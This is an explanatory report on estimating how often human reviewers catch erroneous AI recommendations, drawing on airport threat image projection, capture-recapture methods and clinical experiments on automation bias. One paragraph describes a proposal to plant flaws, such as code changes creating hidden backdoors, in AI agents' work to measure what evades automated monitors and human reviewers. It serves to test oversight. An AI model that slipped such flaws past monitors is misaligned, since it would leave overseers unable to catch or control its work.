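Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the security officer, or screener, presses a button to report a suspected prohibited item, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener must examine the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The share of fakes a screener finds is the hit rate, the airport's equivalent of a catch rate. The news agency Agence Europe reported that an EU regulation in force from February 2008 set requirements for the technique, including regular updates to the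 library of fake images. Screeners in the EU whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many fakes it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from luck. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 fakes per screener depending on the half-year. The number rose over time because screeners found more of the fakes, and when nearly everybody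 scores close to the maximum, the scores no longer separate them.

For a dosing tool, the hospital could plant 100 wrong doses among the month's recommendations. If the pharmacists catch 70, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 78%. Dividing the 300 real near misses by 70% gives an estimated 429 wrong recommendations, of which 129 escaped. The hospital can make this estimate without reviewing any accepted orders, but the planted errors must be as hard to catch as the real ones. If the pharmacists catch 90 of the planted errors but only 70% of the real ones, the estimate drops to 33 escapes when the true number is about 129.

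#### Realism

The airport studies suggest that planted errors tend to be too easy to catch. Buser and colleagues compared the fakes with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Screeners who found more fakes also did better on covert tests, so an airport can use the fakes to rank screeners or follow a trend. But a 90% hit rate on fakes does not mean that screeners will find 90% of real weapons.

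In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 such images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem was mostly placement. Screeners found something wrong with 65% of the items projected onto loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% of those projected into a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could search for the flaws instead of for weapons.

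Planted errors can be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests whether AI programs can find 100 errors planted in research papers. The programs found every error in the first set, and making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence that explains how the researchers calculated their main measure. For a dosing tool, the equivalent would be a missing warning about a drug interaction, which is probably harder to notice than a dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg.

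*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure that takes an independently verified answer and changes one thing in it, so the exact error is known. According to the paper, using the procedure in patient care would require validation with clinical cases and clinical judges. Errors first caught in an audit would make good material, because at least one pharmacist has missed each of them.

#### Frequency

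Planting errors makes them more common, which changes how well people look for them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in a single session that they knew was a study, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues think rarity is the most likely explanation for the higher miss rate, partly because false alarms also moved in the expected direction, though that change was not statistically significant.

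A hospital that planted 100 errors among 10,000 orders would raise the error rate in the example month from 4% to 5%, which pharmacists would hardly notice. If the tool made only ten errors a month, the same 100 would make errors eleven times as common. Pharmacists would presumably become more alert, and the measured catch rate would be higher than in a month without planted errors. Airports put fake threats into 1% to 4% of bags partly to keep screeners alert, and because they do this all the time, that alertness is part of normal work.

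#### Awareness of the test

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system was monitoring them. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case during normal work. People in both settings knew, or could have guessed, that tests might occur. Recognising a particular test makes the estimate less accurate than merely expecting tests does, so a planted dose should have the same version number, layout and timing as a real one.

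Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who flags a bag and learns that it held no fake threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A pharmacist who queried a dose and read "this is not a test" might relax in the same way, just when a real error is most likely. Airports counter this with covert tests, which the system doesn't announce.

#### Removing the planted error

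A fake gun on an X-ray screen can't hurt anybody because the bag contains no gun, but if a pharmacist accepts a planted dose of 50 mg of morphine, a nurse may give it unless something stops the order. The software would have to hold every planted order whatever the pharmacist decides, then reveal the test, show the tool's real recommendation and require a new decision. It shouldn't plant an error unless it can confirm that the hold is working. Even then, a pharmacist might phone the ward with the dose before the software reveals the test.

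Using invented patients avoids most of this danger. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked the cases from any official interpretation. A radiologist who reads images in batches will rarely question an unknown name, but a pharmacist who knows the ward may. For drugs as dangerous as morphine, losing some realism seems acceptable.

The hospital also has to leave planted errors out of its near-miss rate, because including 70 caught in a month would raise the count from 300 to 370. It should plant some correct cases too, as Evans and colleagues did, to see whether pharmacists are rejecting everything.

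Planted errors can also test the steps before human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change that creates a hidden way into the system, across all the work of an AI company's agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It then proposes measuring the share of flaws that neither automatic monitors nor people identify, including those that never reach a human reviewer. Likewise, a hospital whose software approves routine orders by itself should plant errors before that step as well as among the orders pharmacists see.

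### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between two fallible reviewers. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who in 1896 wanted to count the fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who separately used it for waterfowl in 1930. A biologist marks and releases some fish, then catches more. If 60% of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about 60% of all the fish.

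Two pharmacists can search the same recommendations for errors without seeing each other's answers. The first finds 60 and the second finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The first therefore found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If that is how well the first pharmacist finds errors in general, the 60 on the first list are 60% of the total, which must be 100:

$$\text{total errors}\approx\frac{60\times50}{30}=100$$

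| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer found it** | 30 | 30 |
| **First reviewer missed it** | 20 | 20 (estimated) |

The two reviewers together found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. Somebody has to match their lists item by item because the calculation needs the number of errors found by only the first reviewer, only the second, and both, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains.

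Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 84 to 115 for the total. When the counts are small, a single shared error can change the estimate a lot. If one reviewer had found six errors and the other five, with three in common, the estimate would be 10, but with two in common it would be 15. Webster and Kemp also showed that widely used versions of the formula often underestimate the total.

#### Shared blind spots

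A more serious source of underestimates is the assumption that each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it. If both pharmacists consult a dosing table that is wrong for one drug, they may both miss 40 additional errors. Their lists wouldn't change and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 140, and they would have missed 60 errors instead of 20.

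The estimate can be too low even when the reviewers work separately and neither has a faulty table. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 errors, and about 41 of these are the same, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 errors in all, of which they have found 59. They would conclude that they had missed two errors when they had missed 41, because both found the same errors easy to spot.

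Mammography gives an idea of how many errors a second reviewer can miss when both reviewers see the same information. In *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 134 women with breast cancer whom radiologists had previously cleared. In 54% of cases, the cancer was not visible on the earlier image, so a second reader could not have found it there. Another 12% were screening errors in which the radiologist had missed suspicious signs, which a second reader might have caught. Similarly, a second pharmacist cannot detect an allergy from a chart that omits it.

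The estimate can also be too high. If one pharmacist concentrates on doses and the other on interactions, their lists will overlap very little. But reviewers more often have similar training and information, which makes the estimate too low. It is therefore usually safer to treat a capture-recapture total as a minimum. Choosing reviewers who differ helps, for example one who works from the chart and one who also talks to the patient. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different AI programs were surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they caught, but that all of them together might still miss whole categories.

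### Multiplying miss rates

The same assumption of independence underlies a common argument for pairing people with AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a test of an AI program's safety should consider the person who works with it, since even an imperfect program can catch what a tired researcher overlooks. In one scenario, a person spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and the program spots 70%. Radpour multiplies the miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that together they will miss only 6% of the hazards.

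The exact rule uses the program's miss rate on the hazards that the person misses:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{person misses})\times P(\text{program misses, given that the person did})$$

The program misses 30% of the hazards that fool the person only if those hazards are as hard for it as the average hazard. If it misses 60% of them, both miss 12% of all hazards. If it misses all of them, both miss 20%, and the program has added nothing. The two separate miss rates are therefore compatible with any joint rate from zero to 20%.

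Radpour describes correlated errors, such as those of people who defer to wrong AI output, as the most dangerous case, but leaves them out of the table of projected gains. Radpour also argues that when the program acts as an advisor or auditor, its errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. That is plausible for fatigue, because a program doesn't tire, but much less plausible when the chart misleads both the person and the program, or when the person reads the program's answer before looking at the chart.

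Both kinds of dependence are present in the worked month. The tool was wrong on 4% of orders and the pharmacists' initial decisions on 5.8%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 23 of the 10,000 orders. Both were initially wrong on 80, because some patients were hard for anybody to dose. The pharmacists also gave up a right answer on 40 other orders where the tool was wrong. The month ended with 100 escaped errors, more than four times the prediction. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how much wrong advice lowers people's accuracy, but multiplying the separate error rates would have hidden both kinds of dependence.

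### Errors that staff catch and don't record

Near misses can also go uncounted when the person who catches the error leaves no record of it. *Fix and forget or fix and report* reports interviews with 40 people at a Canadian hospital, 15 of them nurses. Most fixed the problems they found without reporting them. Some of their reasons involved paperwork and confusion over what "near miss" means, but several concerned the patient. One nurse who couldn't read a dose on an order phoned the doctor, and filed no report because the mistake hadn't affected the patient. Staff tended to see each problem as a single event involving one patient, and fixing it as their job.

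Staff also got used to recurring problems. Requests for scans went missing so often that nobody reported it. A nurse educator described nurses who would open five or six dry alcohol swabs to find a wet one and then carry on, until one of them finally asked why the swabs were dry. A faulty dosing tool could go unreported in the same way. If it kept proposing adult doses for children, each pharmacist might correct the dose in seconds, and nobody would tell the people who could fix the tool. Staff may be more likely to report serious errors. When asked about a prescription a hundred times too high, one practical nurse agreed that it should be reported.

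Unreported catches make the calculated catch rate too low, the opposite of the effect of undiscovered escapes. If pharmacists in the example month reported only 30 of their 300 near misses and the audit still estimated 95 accepted errors, the hospital would calculate a catch rate of 22% and might conclude that its pharmacists were hardly checking.

### The eye surgery study

Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan recorded more near misses after it introduced an AI system that uses tablet photographs to check that staff have the right patient, eye and artificial lens. Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system*, compared 18,767 eye operations before the change with 18,762 after it. Staff reported nine near misses before the change, or 0.048% of operations. The system identified 30 afterwards, or 0.16%. Of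 these, 26 involved preparing a lens and four involved placing a surgical drape on the wrong side.

In these events the program catches the staff's errors, the reverse of a near miss involving AI advice. But the study also suggests that staff reports were incomplete. If staff made mistakes equally often in both periods, their earlier reports captured at most about 30% of the near misses that the system would have found.

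The study can't confirm that assumption, because the hospital changed its safety check and its method of counting at the same time. The increase might come from better detection, more mistakes, or staff preparing lenses less carefully once they knew the tablet would check. Actual errors rose from one to five, which could be due to chance. Tabuchi and colleagues think better detection likely explains this rise too, and suggest using capture-recapture to estimate how much staff had under-reported. The study was also retrospective and took place at one hospital.

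Four of the five errors occurred in operations where staff hadn't used the system. Two of these involved lenses the system had not yet learned to recognise, a group that made up 7.3% of lens operations. Before its introduction, the system had scored 100% on 300 test cases, half of them deliberately wrong, so testing with planted errors had not revealed this gap. In the fifth case, the system repeatedly indicated that the team had prepared the wrong eye, but after eight attempts the nurse had still not managed to tell the surgeon, who gave the anaesthetic injection on the wrong side. A log that counted every warning as a caught error would have wrongly recorded this one as caught.

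### Logs and voluntary reports

*Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges et al., 2020) describes a non-AI system in which any member of the team can stop an operation by pressing "No Go", and the team must resolve the problem before surgery. Staff used it 17 times in 487 orthopaedic operations. The researchers, several of whom hold shares in the company, believe that ordinary precautions might have caught these errors but that staff probably would not have recorded them. Pressing "No Go" creates a record, even if staff fix the problem and then forget about it.

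The resulting rate, about 3.5%, is more than 20 times the rate in the Japanese study. The two rates are a poor guide to which hospitals were safer, because the orthopaedic count included mistakes such as a wrong date of birth. A rate taken from logs doesn't depend on what people choose to report, but it still depends on what the designer chose to count.

Logs of AI advice also miss events outside the software. A pharmacist may phone the doctor before entering a decision, or a nurse may throw away a wrong dose at the bedside. Voluntary reports can include these events and explain how somebody noticed the error, which a pair of doses in a database can't. Like the aviation reports, they are poor for estimating rates but useful for understanding errors.

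The hospital can also check the two sources against each other. If a log holds 200 near misses and staff file 40 reports about the same tool, and 32 of those reports match log entries, the log captured 80% of the reported events. Capture-recapture then gives a total of 250 near misses, 50 of them outside the log. Staff are probably more likely to report an event when the software has just made them correct it, which increases the overlap, so the true number outside the log may well be higher.

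## How often people catch wrong AI advice

Most measurements of the catch rate come from experiments, where researchers can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong and so don't need an audit to find the errors people missed. They usually report the catch rate as accuracy on the cases where the advice was wrong. In the experiments below, it ranges from about 12% to 89%.

### Mammograms and breast-imaging reports

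In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion for cancer, and showed a suggested category with each image. The radiologists believed an AI program had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

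Those last three figures are catch rates. The fall from 80% overstates the harm of the wrong suggestions, because the readers scored 80% when the AI suggested the right answer. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 65% alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 45 percentage points rather than 60. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, groups the experiment with other small or non-randomised studies that point to harm but don't establish how large or lasting it is.

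In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, each read 15 invented breast-imaging reports with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" attached. Every report had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a report, and half of all the estimates were wrong.

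The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45% of cases with a wrong one. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 91% and 89% of cases. The gap was most dangerous when the patient had cancer and the estimate was falsely low. Early-stage residents chose the right step in 48% of those cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was sensible.

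The residents also gave each case a category of suspicion, and on that task the early-stage group's catch rate was 39% instead of 45%. The catch rate for the same people and the same wrong advice can therefore depend on which decision counts as final. The residents read written reports, not images, and a language model wrote both the reports and the estimates. Two radiologists checked every case and set the right answers by consensus.

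### Accuracy before and after the advice

Recording what people decide before they see the advice shows how much of a low catch rate is due to the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of hands and arms. The AI was a real program that had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 hospital examinations. Participants first judged each image without help. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the program, and finally its verdict with a percentage confidence.

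On the nine examinations where the program was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% before any advice to 57.5% after all of it. Students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. The comparison is rough, because the figures from before the advice count single images and those from after it count whole examinations. Most participants also worked on a home computer or a phone, which are poorly suited to looking for fractures. The fall was not among the changes that Rainey and colleagues found statistically significant.

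Before seeing any advice, the radiographers were right on 62% of the examinations that the program got wrong and 49% of those it got right. The program happened to make its errors on cases they found easier, which presumably helped them catch more of those errors.

Liu compared people's accuracy before and after misleading advice in several public datasets. In an experiment on judging art, 244 people without special expertise made 24 judgements each, and the advice was wrong on five. Accuracy on those five fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. In a dermatology experiment, 223 participants with an average of 15 years' experience in the field also made 24 judgements each, with wrong advice on five. Their accuracy on those five fell from 51% to 44%.

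The two groups started with almost the same accuracy on the misleading cases, so the ten-point gap between their catch rates came from how they responded to the advice. Let b be the share of wrong recommendations on which the person's initial decision was right, r the share of those on which the person kept the right answer, and s the share of initially wrong decisions that the person still managed to correct. The catch rate is then:

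$$c=b\,r+(1-b)\,s$$

Participants who started out right kept their answer 67% of the time in the art experiment and 85% of the time in dermatology. Multiplying these by the initial accuracy gives 51% × 67% = 34% for art and 51% × 85% = 43% for dermatology, which almost equal the observed catch rates. So s must have been close to zero, meaning that almost nobody ended up right when the person and the program both started out wrong. The catch rate was therefore how often people knew the answer multiplied by how often they stuck to it, apart from a small error because Liu averages over participants.

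In Liu's third example, 258 people planned trips in tasks of varying complexity and uncertainty. Their accuracy after misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task. This range is a poor measure of differences in resistance to bad advice, because accuracy had varied in nearly the same way before the advice, which lowered it on average only from 47% to 46%. Similarly, a hospital ward may have a low catch rate because its cases are harder rather than because its staff are more credulous, and reviewers can't tell which from the log unless it includes initial decisions.

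### Catch rates worked out from agreement

Some studies report how often people agreed with the AI rather than how often they caught its errors. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analyses four experiments in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's advice and decided again. It reports the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI and the share of those agreements that were wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of all final decisions that matched a wrong AI answer. Dividing that by the AI's error rate gives the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted.

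In the experiment on heart traces (ECGs), 79% of final decisions agreed with the AI and 27% of those agreements were wrong, so clinicians ended with a wrong AI diagnosis in about 21% of cases. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases, so they accepted about 71% of its errors and caught at most 29%. The share they caught may be lower because a heart trace can have many possible diagnoses, and a clinician who rejects the AI's wrong one can pick another that is also wrong.

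The same calculation gives a catch rate of about 68% for 12 radiologists looking for knee injuries on MRI scans, and at most 55% for 274 specialists and trainees assessing video from inside the bowel. It gives 87% for seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures, but this figure is uncertain because only about 18 of their 84 decisions came with wrong advice. They seem to have accepted that advice in about two of the 18. The paper's stated total is 330 clinicians, but its figures for the four experiments add up to 314.

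The radiologists caught many of the AI's errors because they mostly kept their own answers, whatever the AI recommended. They were right on 79% of all the scans before seeing any advice, and changed their minds on only 6%. Their 68% is therefore weak evidence that they examined the advice carefully. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists too often ignored correct advice.

#### A hidden comparison

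In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could see an AI program's diagnostic suggestions in 140 of them. The program's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, the physician made the same mistake as the program in 19 of the 47 consultations where its leading suggestion was wrong (40%). After adjustment, the rate was 17 percentage points higher when the suggestions were visible (confidence interval −3 to 37), so seeing them may have misled physicians often or not at all.

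Some of the 22 physicians' diagnoses that didn't match the visible wrong suggestion were also wrong, so not all of them were catches. Across the 140 consultations, 79 first diagnoses were right, and 73 first diagnoses matched a correct suggestion. If all 73 are among the 79, physicians were right in at most six of the 51 consultations with wrong advice, so the catch rate was at most 12%. The same calculation gives at most 30% when the suggestions were hidden.

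Physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and the catch rate changes a great deal if a right answer anywhere on the list counts. The list included the right diagnosis in 105 of the 140 consultations. The program's leading suggestion was right in only 89, so physicians must have listed the right diagnosis in at least 16 of the 51 consultations where that suggestion was wrong, a catch rate of at least 31%. A list is a reasonable final decision for a family doctor who is about to order tests, but not for a surgeon about to operate. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and one of the paper's affiliations is the company that makes the program.

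#### Better decisions overall

A rise in overall accuracy doesn't establish how often people catch wrong advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers 12 descriptions of injured children. The providers had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI offered either no help, a summary of the patient's information, or a summary with a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. Providers made more correct decisions with recommendations than with no help.

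Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. They could have accepted every recommendation and caught no errors, or caught half the errors and rejected some correct advice. Similarly, Sánchez reports that AI support in a Swedish screening trial raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't measure how often the radiologists corrected the program.

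Training in AI literacy may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, also cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias.

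The table lists the experiments for which a catch rate can be calculated. The measure in the last column varies by row because, for comparison, some researchers tested people without advice and others tested them only with correct advice.

| Study and participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Catch rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | about 80% with right advice |
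| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | about 80% with right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | 50% | 45% | 77% with right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | 50% | 89% | 91% with right advice |
| Rainey and colleagues, students | 43% | 49% | 59% before the advice |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified radiographers | 43% | 64% | 69% before the advice |
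| Liu, art | 21% | 34% | 51% before the advice |
| Liu, dermatology | 21% | 44% | 51% before the advice |
| Campagner and colleagues, heart traces | 30% | at most 29% | 56% before the advice, all cases |
| Campagner and colleagues, knee scans | 20% | 68% | 79% before the advice, all cases |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot*, first diagnosis | 36% | at most 12% | at most 30% with advice hidden |

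### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Evidence from systems in use is much scarcer, because the errors aren't planted and have to be discovered. A rare example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls reporting suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each case, and for a time a software fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones the tool should have shown.

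Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no warning of the fault, so something about the cases themselves must have led them to discount the scores. For example, if the tool gave a very high score to a family with no history of concern, the person who took the call might well have noticed the mismatch.

The study shows that staff could distinguish wrong scores from right ones to some degree, but it doesn't give a catch rate in the sense used here. It compares scores with those the tool would have produced without the fault, which can themselves be wrong about the child. If staff decided not to investigate, nobody may ever learn whether the child was in danger. An input fault is also probably easier to notice than an error the tool makes when working as designed, because a bad input can produce a score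 that has little to do with the family.

Other evidence from real decisions is less encouraging. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did no better than random when they overrode the algorithm. The Kenyan clinicians caught at most 42% of potentially harmful advice.

### Fewer near misses at Amazon Pharmacy

An online pharmacy has to turn a doctor's prescription into directions a patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth twice a day". Data-entry staff prepare the directions, and a pharmacist checks them before the medicine goes out. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais et al., 2024) reports that near misses fell by 33% when Amazon Pharmacy used MEDIC, an AI system that helps write the directions, in its live system.

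These near misses are errors that pharmacists caught and corrected in the directions. The errors could come from the person entering the directions or from the system's suggestion, so the count isn't limited to wrong AI advice. As with AI advice, the 33% fall in near misses equals the fall in errors only if pharmacists caught the same share of errors as before.

If pharmacists caught 90% of errors both before and after, a third fewer wrong directions reached patients. If the number of errors stayed the same and the catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, four times as many reached them.

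The catch rate could also fall without any pharmacist becoming less careful. Suppose 1,000 directions were wrong before MEDIC, 700 with obvious errors and 300 with subtle ones. If pharmacists caught 95% of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones, they would have caught 815 and missed 185. If MEDIC then prevented 283 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, near misses would fall by 33%, to 546, but errors reaching patients would fall by only 8%, to 171. The pharmacists' overall catch rate would fall from 82% to 76% because a larger share of the remaining errors would be subtle.

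There is no particular reason to think this happened at Amazon Pharmacy. A system that prevents a third of the errors would be a considerable improvement, but confirming that it does so would take an audit of approved directions before and after the change.

### Expertise

In most of the experiments above that compared levels of experience, the more experienced group caught more errors. Judging by the agreement figures in the heart-trace experiment, novices caught at most 18% of the AI's errors and experts at most 45%. This gap is close to the one Dratsch and colleagues found between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists. In the spine X-ray experiment, however, specialists accepted more of the AI's errors than residents did, although only seven orthopaedists took part.

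Expertise can raise both b and r in the formula. Qualified radiographers were more often right than students before they saw the advice, and less likely to change their minds afterwards. They reported in 19% of their responses that the program's verdict had changed their diagnosis, compared with 33% for students. Expertise also helps people judge the advice itself. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at one on a scale of one to five, while early-stage residents rated it at three.

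Even the very experienced radiologists accepted or failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. Experience can also do harm when experts dismiss correct advice, as the radiologists reading knee scans did. The studies compare different people, so they don't prove that more training would make a credulous reader more careful. The advanced residents had both more years of practice and the breast-imaging rotation, and either could explain their result.

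Skill can also decline. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after a period of routine AI use. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes might explain the fall. If AI use does erode skill, it lowers b, and the catch rate will fall over the years even if staff become no more inclined to follow the advice.

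### Plausible errors

People catch an error when it conflicts with something they know. If the correct dose of morphine is 5 mg, they are more likely to catch a recommendation of 50 mg than one of 8 mg. A catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors the tool makes, so a hospital can't assume it will stay the same after the tool changes.

Experimenters choose which errors to include, often without saying how hard the errors would be to notice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used large ones, with a typical gap of 41 percentage points between the sensible and the wrong risk estimate, which may partly explain the advanced residents' 89%. More of the residents might have missed a wrong estimate of 20% where 35% was right, though it would also have misled them less.

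A real program's errors can be convincing. Rainey and colleagues' program reported no abnormality in one X-ray examination that showed one, with 99.3% confidence. In the simulated consultations, many of the program's errors were plausible enough that physicians made the same errors without seeing its advice.

Some errors are almost impossible to see one case at a time. Sánchez describes a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that scored 0.63 in an independent test. The score is the chance that the program rates a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Sánchez, clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside, but nobody noticed in routine use that this program's estimates had become unreliable. An estimated risk of 30% doesn't look wrong for a patient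 whose true risk is 15%. The error only becomes visible when someone compares the estimates for hundreds of patients with what happened to them.

### Workload and time pressure

Checking advice takes time, so reviewers with less time should catch fewer errors, but the evidence for this is fairly indirect. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments in which people had more or less time to use AI advice. When participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. But when they made an initial decision before seeing the advice, those with more time were more likely to abandon that decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

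Time pressure seems to have kept people close to whichever answer came first, the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other. If so, a rushed pharmacist who sees the tool's dose before thinking about the case will catch fewer errors. One who has already worked out a dose may catch more, but may also ignore useful corrections. Neither experiment tested experts in the task, and trauma doctors who make fast decisions every day might behave differently.

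van Zyl reports that recent reviews find automation bias to be more common under time pressure. In the simulated consultations, the researchers looked at how many cases each physician had handled in the previous two hours. The program's benefit appeared to shrink as recent workload rose, but the result was within chance. It concerned overall diagnostic accuracy too, not the catch rate. A hospital that logs the time of each decision could compare catch rates on busy and quiet shifts, though it would need many wrong recommendations to see a difference.

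### Rare errors

In all the experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a working hospital. In the mammography experiment, radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in about one case in three. A pharmacist who checks 50 orders a day from a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 would see one wrong dose every 20 working days on average.

Rarity can lower the catch rate even if the pharmacist remains just as attentive, because the same warning sign becomes weaker evidence of an error. Suppose that a dose looks surprisingly high in 80% of the cases where the tool is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right. The sign is 16 times as common with wrong doses as with right ones. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a surprising dose is wrong:

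$$\text{odds that the dose is wrong, given the sign}=\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{80\%}{5\%}$$

| AI error rate (e) | Chance that a surprising dose is wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 87% |
| 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

A pharmacist should nearly always reject a dose that looks too high if the tool suggesting it is wrong 30% of the time. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 times, about 98 of every 100 such doses are correct, so a pharmacist who accepts them all is acting sensibly in nearly every case. For morphine, a 1.6% chance of a fatal error is probably still worth a phone call to the doctor, but many people would stop calling after 50 calls that found no error.

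People also learn from the advice they have seen. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which a program's advice was good 80% of the time for 20 moves and then, without warning, only 20% of the time. Participants ended with a good move 70% of the time just before the change and 21% of the time in the five moves after it, close to what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. They recovered to 33% in the last five moves. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get comparably worse. A hospital whose reliable dosing tool receives a faulty update should therefore expect its staff to catch the fewest errors in the first days.

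In Evans and colleagues' study of planted mammograms, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. This experiment comes closest to testing the effect of rarity itself. It makes it plausible that people also miss more wrong AI recommendations when those are rare, but the radiologists were looking for disease rather than checking advice, so the study doesn't show how large that effect would be.

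However, laboratory studies could underestimate how often people catch wrong advice in practice. Experiments have low stakes, since nobody is hurt if a participant accepts a wrong diagnosis. Participants usually can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or return to the case an hour later, all of which help real staff notice errors. Working pharmacists may also know their tool's weaknesses after using it for a year, whereas most participants were using the program for the first time. Rainey and colleagues' participants evidently learned something, because their trust in the program fell from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3 during the study.

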